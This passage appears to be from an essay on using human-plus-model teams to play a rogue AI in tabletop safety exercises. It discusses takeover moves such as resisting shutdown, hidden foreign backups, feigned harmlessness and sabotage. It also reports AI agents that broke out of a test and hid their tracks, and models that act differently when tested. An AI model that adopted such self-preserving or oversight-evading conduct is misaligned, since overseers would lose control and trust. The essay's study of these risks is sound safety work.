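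GPT-5 would have looked like a better judge on the usual measure, which is the correlation across all answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, mainly because they reflected which questions had attracted good answers. Similarly, a strategist might be good at telling which rounds went well for the AI without knowing which of three drafts to play, so a general reputation for good judgment is a poor estimate of r.

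Comparing drafts directly may work better than scoring them one by one. When GPT-5 chose between two answers, it captured 61% of the possible improvement by comparing them directly, against 21% by scoring each separately. The advantage was not reliable with four answers. All the judges were models and the answers came from ordinary chatbot use, so the tests support the arithmetic but don't indicate how well a human would judge a rogue AI's moves.

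### Where the formula is too simple

**Similar drafts.** The formula assumes the drafts are independent, but a model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers exceeded 0.8, on a measure where identical texts score 1. Using several models may not help much, since answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

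Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will look fairly similar on this measure. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. But their own test did find a strong favorite. When 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest used many rarer images. Among answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river. If a model had a favorite move that it proposed 85% of the time, three separate drafts would all repeat it in about 61% of rounds.

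Many of the rarer images appeared only when a model offered several metaphors in one answer. A strategist will therefore probably get more variety by asking for a list of different moves than by asking for one move several times. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) recommend having the model write short summaries first, then revise them to be bolder and more distinct before adding detail. They report that this makes models' ideas more diverse but has almost no effect on the diversity of people's ideas.

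Drafts that look different can still have the same weaknesses. If the quality of any two drafts is correlated at c, the gain from selection is multiplied by √(1 − c). At c = 0.5, a good judge with ten drafts gains 0.87 instead of 1.23. The loss could be much larger in practice. In a small pilot by Landesberg with 24 questions, a judge choosing among answers from a single model captured only 2% of the possible improvement.

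The formula also keeps r the same however many drafts there are. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that AI judges were less accurate at identifying the one sound piece of work when it was among several flawed ones than when it was paired with just one. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. But people can also tire or lose track. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a small case study of students making music with AI, found that the number of options often overwhelmed them. One recalled that at first every idea seemed good. The students were novices, and an experienced strategist might cope better.

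A human can improve a draft as well as choose one, and the two skills may be separate. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes an experiment in which students rated design proposals from GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. Expertise and creative ability predicted how good the revisions were, but accuracy in judging the model's proposals did not. A strategist who judges drafts poorly (a low r) might therefore still turn a mediocre draft into a good move. De Freitas and colleagues warn that reading a model's ideas can make it harder to think of different ones, so the strategist should write down at least one idea before looking at the drafts.

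The most serious problem is that r is probably lower for moves unlike any the strategist has seen, and these are the moves a superhuman player would add. Suppose unfamiliar drafts vary twice as much in quality as familiar ones, so the best are far better. If r is 0.8 for familiar moves and 0.3 for unfamiliar ones, a strategist choosing from ten drafts gains 1.23 when the drafts are familiar but only 0.92 when they are unfamiliar.

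People can sometimes recognize a good idea that they failed to come up with. Kokotajlo accepted the reader's strategies for Agent-4 as plausible, but he had a written argument and time to think about it.

Research on how companies screen new product ideas is less encouraging. De Freitas and colleagues review evidence that people who say they want creative ideas associate novelty with impracticality. They are even less likely to favor very novel ideas when they have many to assess, and can mistake fluent writing for quality. A strategist with three minutes to choose among several polished drafts faces both problems. None of these studies tested whether people can recognize a plan better than any they could have made themselves, so the size of these effects in the AI seat is unknown.

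Asking the model to recommend a draft may help, but asking it to explain the recommendation could lead to a worse choice. In a field experiment that De Freitas and colleagues describe, evaluators made better decisions when an AI system told them to accept or reject an idea without giving reasons. Adding written reasons made them follow the advice more often, especially advice to reject, but didn't make them better at spotting when it was wrong. A cautious model's reasons could lead a strategist to reject the boldest good draft. The strategist could instead ask the model for the strongest case for each draft before rating any.

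### The adjudicator's ceiling

The adjudicator can credit a plan only as far as they can see why it would work. A facilitator who knows little about data centers, for example, may see no advantage in the foreign backup. The red cell's good idea then has no effect, and the other players never learn that it was possible.

The opposite mistake is easier to make late in the game. The strategist might declare, "The AI persuades the chief of staff to oppose the shutdown." This contains no plan, but the facilitator lets it succeed because the AI in the scenario is superhumanly persuasive. Once the players notice that a careful plan would have done no better, they have little reason to make one. A facilitator can assume that the AI will carry out a plan with superhuman skill and still ask what the AI offers the chief of staff and why that would be enough.

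Asking for reasons is also risky, because a bad plan can come with a convincing explanation. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested 22 language models as adjudicators in a horror role-playing game. Each model had to decide whether an action needed a dice roll or succeeded without one, when players described the same action in different words.

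| How the player described the action | Wrong rulings |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 3.6% |
| Left out or played down the risks | 6.8% |
| Claimed expertise | 9.6% |
| Gave a plausible but irrelevant reason | 17.1% |

Almost all the mistakes favored the player. Models wrongly waived a required roll 9.3% of the time but called for an unnecessary one only 0.1% of the time. Newer models were not consistently better, and GPT-5.4 ruled incorrectly on 43% of the actions that came with an irrelevant reason.

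Whoever plays a rogue AI can do much the same as these players. Saying that a superintelligence will easily manage something resembles a claim of expertise, and a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any move. Chen and colleagues left out persuasion and other social skills because human game masters disagree too much about them. A rogue AI uses these skills most in a tabletop exercise, so mistakes there could be more common and harder to detect. The results don't show how often a human facilitator would fall for the same wording.

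### How much the adjudicator changes

In *Thumb on the scale*, an October 2026 paper on adjudication practice, Epstein cites a warning by the war-gaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin that adjudicators are the dominant players in a game, not impartial controllers. Because adjudicators decide what each move achieves, they control the world that everyone else responds to. Epstein, who founded a company that runs such exercises, tested how much that role can matter.

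The exercise concerned a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the seven roles was the next generation of AI agents. All the players followed a script. For each action, the script gave the odds of success and a list of points for and against. The adjudicator turned these into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein then replayed 378 actions from nine games with the same dice rolls but different adjudicators:

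| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that changed when the same model ruled again |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | A rulebook | None |
| Semi-rigid | A rulebook, with adjustments by a model | 2.9% (Claude Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Free | A model | 15.9% (Claude Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The action succeeded under the rulebook, which set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll. Gemini, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

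Changes like this can decide whether the AI characters get what they want. One of the exercise's main findings was that the next generation of agents took up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine when a panel of four models adjudicated. The moves and dice were identical, so better play cannot explain the difference. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but total successes rose by only 8, so the overall success rate barely reflected the changes.

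Consistent rulings can still be wrong. Epstein's rulebook bases the target on the player's own estimate of success, so a confident player gets an easier roll. It also adds up to 3 to the roll when the points in favor outnumber those against, and each +1 usually raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. A hybrid team could exploit this by using its model to generate more points in favor. Epstein had no human adjudicators and no correct answers to compare with, so the experiment measures only how much rulings vary. The panel's models could answer that they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, which is a worrying sign for moves that are hard to understand.

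The US Army War College's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (2025) describes people and models adjudicating together. Student teams played a three-day campaign over Taiwan and submitted plans, usually 5 to 10 pages long. The instructors uploaded both sides' plans to a language model, which identified where they conflicted and recommended an outcome. In major combat, the instructors decided the result and the model estimated the losses. The instructors also corrected facts the model had invented and sometimes changed outcomes to give students a particular problem to solve.

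In this first trial, the instructors didn't tell the model how to judge the plans, so it chose three criteria itself: the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well the plan combined different kinds of forces, and how it handled allies. These were sensible for a military campaign and close to what the college teaches. But a rogue AI's best move might depend on something else, such as looking harmless for six months, which a model that chose similar criteria could easily undervalue. A facilitator should set the criteria in advance and include the rogue AI's goals among them.

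The instructors considered the trial a success, but they had more time than most facilitators. They briefed students on the main results immediately and gave them the full report 30 to 60 minutes later, by which time a round of the AI 2027 exercise would be over.

### When is each one the limit?

The model limits the team when its best draft is no better than the move the strategist would have played anyway. This can happen because the drafts all repeat one idea, are out of character, or are based on too little knowledge of the situation. Even a better judge gains little from ten nearly identical drafts, so the team instead needs a stronger model, a fuller briefing or a request for different kinds of moves.

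The human is the limit when the drafts include a much better move than the one the team plays. This is most likely when the human has many drafts to read in little time, and the better plan is unfamiliar and plainly worded while a weaker one is familiar and reads well. A team can check for this afterwards by asking several experts to rank the drafts without knowing which one it chose. If the experts often prefer the same rejected draft, the team should work on its judgment before it asks for more ideas. The human can also be the limit after choosing well, if the plan depends on a conversation that the strategist handles badly.

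The facilitator's judgment is the limit when a better plan would not have produced a better result. A second facilitator can rule on the same declarations, including the reasons given for them, to show how much the result depended on the first facilitator. An informed facilitator can usually follow the AI's plans in the early rounds. In the last rounds, even if a model drafted a superhuman plan and the strategist chose it, the facilitator could not reliably tell it from a plan that only sounded superhuman.

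## How does hybrid play compare with humans alone and models alone?

No published experiment appears to have compared how humans alone, models alone and hybrid teams play the AI. First-hand accounts of playing the AI, such as Adler's, describe people playing without a model and include no comparison group. The closest evidence comes from war games, followed by games of negotiation and deception, cybersecurity tests, experiments on ordinary tasks, and chess.

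A full comparison needs results for all three, because a team can beat one of its members and still lose to the other. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write P for performance, H for the human and A for the AI, and distinguish two quantities:

- **Augmentation:** P(H + A) − P(H), the team's advantage over the human alone.
- **Synergy:** P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the team's advantage over its better member.

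Suppose a strategist alone scores 50 on some scale, a model alone scores 70, and the two together score 62. The model helped the strategist, so augmentation is +12, but the model would have scored higher alone, so synergy is −8. The CIA and IQT Labs game had no control group, so it could not measure augmentation or synergy.

### War games

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tried both model-only and mixed play in a game called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, held on November 28, 2025. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases:

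1. **Model-only play:** AI ran a complete game by itself. The story was coherent, but there were critical procedural failures.
2. **Cooperative play:** People played with an AI that helped with adjudication, explained the rules and interpreted what players intended. It was good at teaching the game but often inaccurate in carrying out the rules.
3. **Cooperative play with structured rules:** The organizers repeated the test with the rules in a more structured format. The AI followed them much better, and its rulings were clearer.

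The rewritten rules probably contributed more to the improvement between the last two phases than human help did, since people were present in both. Practice may also have contributed. The Centre published no scores and reported no human-only game, so it is unclear whether the mixed groups played better than officers alone would have. In the cooperative phases, the AI's main job was closer to that of a referee's assistant than that of a red cell member. A rogue AI exercise has far fewer formal rules, so a model's procedural mistakes would do less damage.

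*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes the human-only comparison that the NATO trial lacked, but no hybrid teams. In its wargame, national security experts advised the US President during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then planned a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Language models played the same game separately by simulating whole teams, including their discussions.

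In the conference version of their paper, Lamparth and colleagues report 107 experts in 21 teams and test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a later version, they report 214 experts in 48 teams and add GPT-4o. They also say there that the simulated players' backgrounds came from the first 107 human players, so the 214 experts include the original 107, and adding the two figures would count those people twice.

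In the later version, the experts and GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. But similarity to experts isn't the same as quality, and the designers deliberately gave the game no best action. A model could be useful to a red cell precisely where it differs from experts.

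In the simulated discussions, the imaginary players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony." Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. A strategist who asked one of these models to simulate a committee of scheming AIs would probably have received the same opinion several times. All three models are now old, however, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would handle the same request.

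NSI Cyber and Tech Center's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a smaller comparison, in which a human committee and a committee played by GPT-4 managed the same Taiwan crisis at the same time. Because there was only one committee of each type, chance could explain many of the differences between them.

### Diplomacy players with an AI adviser

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. Players write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Cicero, an AI system that Meta introduced in 2022, combines a language model with separate strategic planning to play the full game, including the conversations.

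Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. Their study comes closest to comparing all three types of play, because it included people with advice, people without it and Cicero itself. It covered 12 games and 41 human players, some of them complete novices. Each turn, the software randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

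People gained the most points on turns when they had both move and message advice. Move advice alone helped slightly, while message advice alone was associated with worse results. The effects were small, and having no advice lowered a player's expected gain by only about 0.05 points per turn. Novices benefited most visibly. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, one was eliminated and the rest finished with more territory than they started with.

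Cicero won 8 of the 12 games in the series with advice. If each person played once, people held 41 of the 84 seats and won from at most four of them (about 10%), while Cicero won from about 19% of its seats. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes an earlier series without advice, in which Cicero won 20 of 24 games. People therefore won from at most 6% of their seats in that series. These rough calculations suggest that advice helped people but left them well behind the AI alone. But the two series had different players, and people won few games in either.

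How much advice people accepted depended on their experience:

| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Sometimes players had good reason to ignore the adviser. In one game, a player representing Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. The adviser suggested messages to Russia that feigned ignorance about the attack. The player instead kept the city by asking for support from Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw. The adviser could also recommend attacking someone the player wanted as an ally. A strategist playing the rogue AI could have the same trouble if the model drafts moves for a plan other than the strategist's.

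But veterans may also reject good moves that look wrong. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, discusses Diplodocus, a related system that plays Diplomacy without conversation. Diplodocus played very well using strategies that experienced players usually avoid. It often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and pushed into places that were easier to defend. An expert choosing among its suggested moves might have rejected the ones that people could learn the most from.

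### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested whether people spoil a model's good proposals. Their 243 participants traded colored chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colors differently and didn't know the others' values, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Every participant played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

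- The Advisor proposed an action, which the player could accept, edit or ignore.
- The Coach commented on an action the player had already drafted.
- The Delegate acted for the player, who could not change or veto its decision.

Players could always decline the help and act alone. The Advisor therefore resembles a model that drafts moves for a strategist to select, whereas the Delegate's human partner decides only when to hand over a turn. The following results come from adding the estimated effect of each form of help to the human-only score:

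| Type of play | Share of the maximum possible group gain |
|---|---|
| People alone | 53.7% |
| People with access to the Advisor | 54.3% |
| People with access to the Coach | 56.3% |
| People with access to the Delegate | 62.1% |
| Models alone, in simulation | 59.5% |

Of the three forms of help tested, only the Delegate came close to producing a reliable improvement, and its result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the three tests. The difference between the Delegate games and the model-only simulations is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence of synergy. The human-only figure comes from an earlier study, although the rules and recruitment were the same.

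Participants nevertheless preferred the Advisor, which 44% wanted to use again, compared with 19% for the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to a "human filter." People edited or ignored the model's proposals and went back to cautious, even-looking trades, such as one chip for one chip. A strategist could similarly impose their own sense of fairness on a misaligned AI that has no reason to share it.

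The trading data support this explanation only in part. Completed trades that began with the Advisor's help were almost as numerous as the Delegate's and created almost as much joint gain (3.20 against 3.29). The big difference was in offers people made without help, which produced a joint gain of 3.11 in Delegate games but 2.68 in Advisor games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's offers improved the market for everyone. If so, the Delegate's advantage did not come only from keeping people away from the model's proposals.

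Time pressure may have made matters worse, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the model used more than ten of them. A team with half an hour in a tabletop exercise has more time to consider a draft. The game also rewarded trades that made the group better off, so it is weak evidence of how well a team would plot against the other players.

### A human werewolf with a model partner

Werewolf is a game of deception in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile side. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two werewolves and six other players. The werewolves choose a victim each night, and the other players try to identify them through discussion and vote to eliminate suspects.

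In the mixed games, one person joined seven language models. A human werewolf therefore had a model as a partner, making the pair one of the few documented human-model adversary teams. The two shared a goal and knew each other's identity, but each spoke for its own character, so there was no selection step.

| Side with the human player | Wins in mixed games | Wins in corresponding model-only games |
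|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | 8 of 10 | 9 of 20 |
| Villagers and their allies | 7 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

The human seems to have helped the werewolves and hurt the villagers, but with so few games, either difference could easily be due to luck. There were no human-only games for comparison. The results justify little more than testing mixed teams in deceptive roles.

Before the model-only games, a questionnaire had measured how assertive or accommodating each model was. Werewolves won 45% of games in two line-ups that gave the role to accommodating models, and only 10% in two that gave it to assertive ones. An agreeable manner may have drawn less suspicion. If so, a strategist who edits drafts to make a rogue AI sound more commanding could make it easier to catch.

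### Cybersecurity exercises

A human can also contribute a plan and leave the model to carry it out. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested models as attackers in two scenarios on an isolated computer network. In expert-planned runs, people had already divided the job into steps. In self-planned runs, the model wrote its own list of steps. In autonomous runs, the model had only an objective and the information it could gather. The table gives the share of steps completed by the four models tested in all three modes.

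| Scenario and model | Expert-planned | Self-planned | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Simpler: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Simpler: GPT-5.1 | 100% | 46% | 20% |
| Simpler: Gemini 3 Pro | 33% | 56% | 36% |
| Harder: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Harder: Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| Harder: GPT-5.1 | 50% | 13% | 19% |
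| Harder: Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 18% | 27% |

Human plans usually helped, and in the harder scenario they helped every model. But these results come from the best runs, and typical runs would look worse. The number of steps also differed between modes. Experts divided the work into 9 or 10 steps, while a model could list as many as 20, which created more opportunities to fail. Claude Opus 4.5 received 100% for its self-planned run because it reached the objective, although it completed only 19 of its 20 steps.

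Because the experts wrote their plans in advance, even the expert-planned runs count as model-only play. They show how much good instructions can help but don't test what a person can add by responding to events. Expert plans may also help less now, at least in hacking, because OpenAI's latest models have broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without human help.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), people worked with an AI assistant during the live contest. Participants expected less of AI after using it, and they blamed faulty reasoning, invented information and code that did not work. Trust fell especially among those who knew the most about such contests. As in Diplomacy, the people best able to spot bad suggestions may also become the least willing to use the AI's help, even when it is good.

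### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same with newer studies, all on generative AI. Both report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. A positive value means the team did better.

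| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with its better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better partner did alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, and the older one covered mostly AI systems that did not generate content, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of a general pattern.

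The update's figure of −0.35 is less reliable than its size suggests. It comes from only 171 effects, because most of the newer experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Individual results also vary so widely that neither average can predict how a particular team will do.

In the 2024 analysis, teams choosing from a fixed set of options did worse than their better member (effect size −0.27). Teams producing open-ended work, such as text or images, did slightly better than theirs (+0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on open-ended work was not, since it was based on only 34 effects.

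A hybrid red cell's work includes both creating, which is writing and revising a move, and deciding, which is picking one of three finished drafts. The results give a modest reason to have the strategist and model build a move together instead of having the strategist only judge finished drafts.

**The stronger partner.** Who was better alone made a larger difference. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both (+0.46). When the AI was better, the team fell short of it (−0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both results:

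| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The people judging birds could catch many of its mistakes, while those judging hotel reviews overruled it when it was right. This fits the selection formula, in which a weak judge loses most of the benefit of good drafts, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

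Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the human and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain (+0.22) was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. The 2026 update found that teams did better when partners divided the work, compared with both humans alone and the better partner alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

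Practice might change these averages. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should study how people learn to work with AI. Most players play the AI at most once, so they have little chance to learn which of the model's suggestions to trust.

### Human–computer chess teams

Humans and computers have also teamed up in chess. In 1998, the former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a computer during the game. The computer could calculate tactics while the human planned for the long term. In the later freestyle format, teams could include several people and several chess programs, or engines. According to Kasparov, as summarized by Ciancarini and Pareschi, weaker players could make up for being weaker by managing their engines well.

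The engines then improved until people could add little to their play. At the end of 2017, AlphaZero, which had learned with a neural network, beat the leading conventional engine, Stockfish, by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. Stockfish itself adopted a neural network in 2020. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), players preparing for tournaments could now treat an engine's recommended move as the best one, and they spent their time trying to understand it instead of questioning it.

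Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention at this stage an "asymmetric error channel," because a person who overrules a much stronger engine has far more chances to worsen its move than to improve it. Research on chess tournaments also found that ordinary playing strength came to matter less in mixed teams, while skill in choosing and configuring the engines came to matter more.

Chess players can check a move against a reliable engine, but the political judgment needed in a rogue AI exercise is much harder to test. A model could therefore become better at it than its human partner without anyone being able to prove it. The partner might then keep overruling the model long after this had stopped helping.

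### What predicts a gain or a loss?

In these studies, the best predictor of whether teaming up helps is which partner would do better alone, and that can change from task to task within a round. A strategist who leaves technical questions to the model but handles reading the other players is therefore more likely to benefit than one who reviews everything the model writes.

Nobody has measured whether the human or the model is better at the central job, deciding what the AI should do next. The Diplomacy results suggest that a novice might do best by accepting most of a good model's moves. An expert has more to add, but the veterans' low acceptance rates suggest that some experts may barely use the model. A team could test which is stronger by having the strategist and the model each write a complete move before seeing the other's, then comparing both with the move the team finally plays.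 If independent experts usually prefer the model's original move, the strategist should intervene less.

More time to examine each proposal may not help a strategist who rejects moves out of habit, because they can use the extra time to turn an unfamiliar plan into a familiar one.

### Why winning is a poor measure

Most of the games in this comparison have a winner or a score, so researchers can easily say which players did best, but a tabletop exercise has a different purpose. War on the Rocks argues that treating a war game as an optimization problem is a category error, because its value lies in the process, such as which information players ignored or how working in a team affected their aggression. An AI player who loses in round six after testing five different safeguards may teach the other participants much more than one who wins in round two because nobody was watching the data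 centers.

Winning also depends on the opposition and the adjudicator, as the "Optimal China" session and Epstein's replays showed. A hybrid team that won more often than a human-only team might have faced weaker opponents or a more generous facilitator.

Comparing results alone can also mislead, because players can get similar results by behaving very differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update their estimates mathematically) in a trading game. Their total gains were similar, but people made concessions out of fairness, the language models traded cautiously and accepted most offers, and the Bayesian agents pursued gains aggressively and often rejected offers. Similarly, a human-only red cell and a hybrid one might each take over the world in half their games, but in ways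 that require different defenses.

Comparing teams by win rate can even favor bad role-play, since a player whose AI is supposed to respect ethical limits could win more often by ignoring them. A fairer comparison would give human-only, model-only and hybrid teams the same goals and starting situation. Experts who don't know who wrote each plan could then judge whether it was feasible, whether it fit the AI's goals and whether it exposed a weakness they had missed.

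## What can be learned from a game played this way?

Organizers might run a rogue AI exercise to train the other players, to discover strategies a misaligned AI could use, or to estimate what a real one would do. A hybrid red cell can help with training and discovery, but it is much less useful for estimation because a real misaligned AI would probably not have a human strategist editing its plans.

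### Training the other players

A journalist who watched US Army War College officers at a war game in 1914 wrote that they played "to get results and experience, to profit by the very mistakes made" (US Army War College, 2026). By that standard, a good red cell gives the other players chances to make mistakes they can learn from.

George Mason University concluded from its Arctic game that an AI adversary can keep up real pressure on human decision-makers. A human partner added to the team can adjust that pressure, for example by delaying a takeover in round two so that the players can test their safeguards. But holding back may be out of character for the AI, in which case the result is weak evidence of how strong its position was. The log should show when the human partner holds back.

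A hybrid red cell can make the debrief after the game less informative. Panda and Reddie consider the debrief essential because players use it to explain the logic of their decisions. A strategist can explain why they chose a draft but can only guess why the model proposed it. Epstein repeats a rule of thumb among war gamers that players accept a defeat when they understand why they lost. If that is right, the missing explanation could frustrate the losers.

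The strategist may also learn less. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that check code for security flaws, summarizes research on people who do knowledge work with language models. Fluent help made them feel they understood a lot, but they learned the least. If the organizers want a safety researcher to practice thinking like a misaligned AI, the researcher should probably play without a model.

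### Discovering strategies

A strategy can be worth knowing about no matter who thought of it, and experts can check after the game whether it would work. Even rejected drafts are useful. A team that gets three drafts a round for ten rounds ends up with 30, most of which the other players never hear.

Teams' plans may vary less if every team uses the same model. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of an "algorithmic monoculture," in which shared models reduce the diversity of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss. Fifty exercises with the same model could keep producing the same few plans, and organizers might wrongly conclude that there were no others.

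A discovery also has to reach someone who can use it. Valentine (2026), in *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, argues that advice about future AI incidents is usually either wrong or redundant, since the people handling an incident will have much better evidence by then. Valentine considers war games useful when they inform decisions today, and gives the policy proposals in *AI 2040* as an example. This overlooks the value of rehearsing even an obvious response, which can save time in an emergency. But whether an idea can inform decisions today is still a good test of a red cell's work. The plan to keep a backup of the AI abroad, for example, is most valuable if a company reads about it and changes its backup rules now.

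### Estimating what a real AI would do

The AI's moves in human-only play are guesses by informed people, while those in model-only play are evidence of how one model behaves under one set of instructions. Payne defends all-model games partly by arguing that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, so researchers need to know how these systems reason about strategy.

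In hybrid play, the human's edits hide some of the model's behavior. If a strategist deletes three clumsy threats, the declared moves make the model look more patient than it was. The unedited drafts are better evidence of how it behaves, although the model wrote them while playing an assigned role.

League and Dawson give a reason to study mixed teams anyway. They expect future strategic decisions to come from people working with AI, so they want to know what the AI advises and how much of its advice people accept. That arrangement fits a President with an AI adviser better than a rogue AI, unless the rogue AI has human accomplices.

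The set-up can also force the behavior that researchers later report as the model's choice. Epstein recommends showing, before any run, that the model could have taken another path. If an AI character must preserve itself and its only options are sabotage and deletion, choosing sabotage reveals very little. A model may also act differently when a scenario looks like a safety test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this in models' judgments about war.

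### What the critics say

Panda and Reddie call war games played entirely by models a category error, because war games are meant to reveal human judgment. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers put people in a simulated crisis and watch how they reason. The players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview, and these are lost if models take every seat. Results about the models themselves are also hard to interpret, since nobody can say exactly why a model made a particular move.

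This objection is convincing for games played entirely by models, but it mostly doesn't apply to a hybrid red cell. Humans still play the President, the company executives and the safety researchers, whose judgment matters most in a rogue AI exercise. The AI is also the only role whose player doesn't need to resemble a person. But a model's moves are still hard to explain, as the debrief shows.

Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and doubts that language models will ever be able to conduct a matrix game as a professional does. In a matrix game, players argue for why their actions should succeed, and an adjudicator weighs the arguments. Cohen has several objections:

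- **Rule-breaking:** In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents broke out of their test and hid their tracks. A model that does this when it faces an impossible task may not respect the rules of a game.
- **Secrecy:** There is little evidence that a model would reliably keep what it learned in a session confidential.
- **Victory:** A model looks for the best way to reach its set goal, whereas people balance their own interests against a general need for stability.
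- **Human quirks:** Models don't arrive with a grudge against the facilitator, and they draw on far more information than even a well-read expert. Real decision-makers hold grudges and forget things.

A human partner largely deals with rule-breaking, at least when the model can only write drafts and has no access to other systems. The partner can also choose a slow scheme over a quick win if the players would learn more from it. Secrecy remains a problem, because the model still receives the AI's goals and whatever the strategist types about private conversations. A model's lack of human quirks would matter a great deal if it played the President, but a superintelligence with a perfect memory and no grudges is believable. Cohen's "ever" is also a strong prediction for an essay that doesn't test any model.

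Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, replaces a commander's judgment with deference. They also argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, so relying on AI gradually weakens it. Human-only and model-only teams avoid automation bias because it requires both a model and a person who defers to it. On a hybrid team, a strategist who accepts every draft appears to be checking the model but isn't. The argument draws on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz and is about real commanders, who make such decisions for years. Someone who plays a rogue AI for one afternoon has little time to lose a skill but can still defer too much.

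### How defenders reply

League and Dawson accept Panda and Reddie's point about human behavior but want to define war games as a way to study decision-makers, human or not. They also argue that researchers should compare AI players with human players, who also have biases and bad days, rather than with a perfect player. This standard is fair for the AI seat, which would otherwise usually go to a tired volunteer with half an hour per round.

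Other defenders emphasize cost. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes current war games as central to strategy but costly and opaque. A hybrid red cell does little to lower the cost, because it still needs a person. It could make play less opaque, but only if the team keeps a good record.

More data will not necessarily improve a game. A War on the Rocks article compares dismissing war games for not being "data-driven" to criticizing a historian for not using regression analysis. That seems right for training. But a claim that hybrid teams play the AI better than people do needs data, because it is about measurable performance.

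### Five ways a game can mislead

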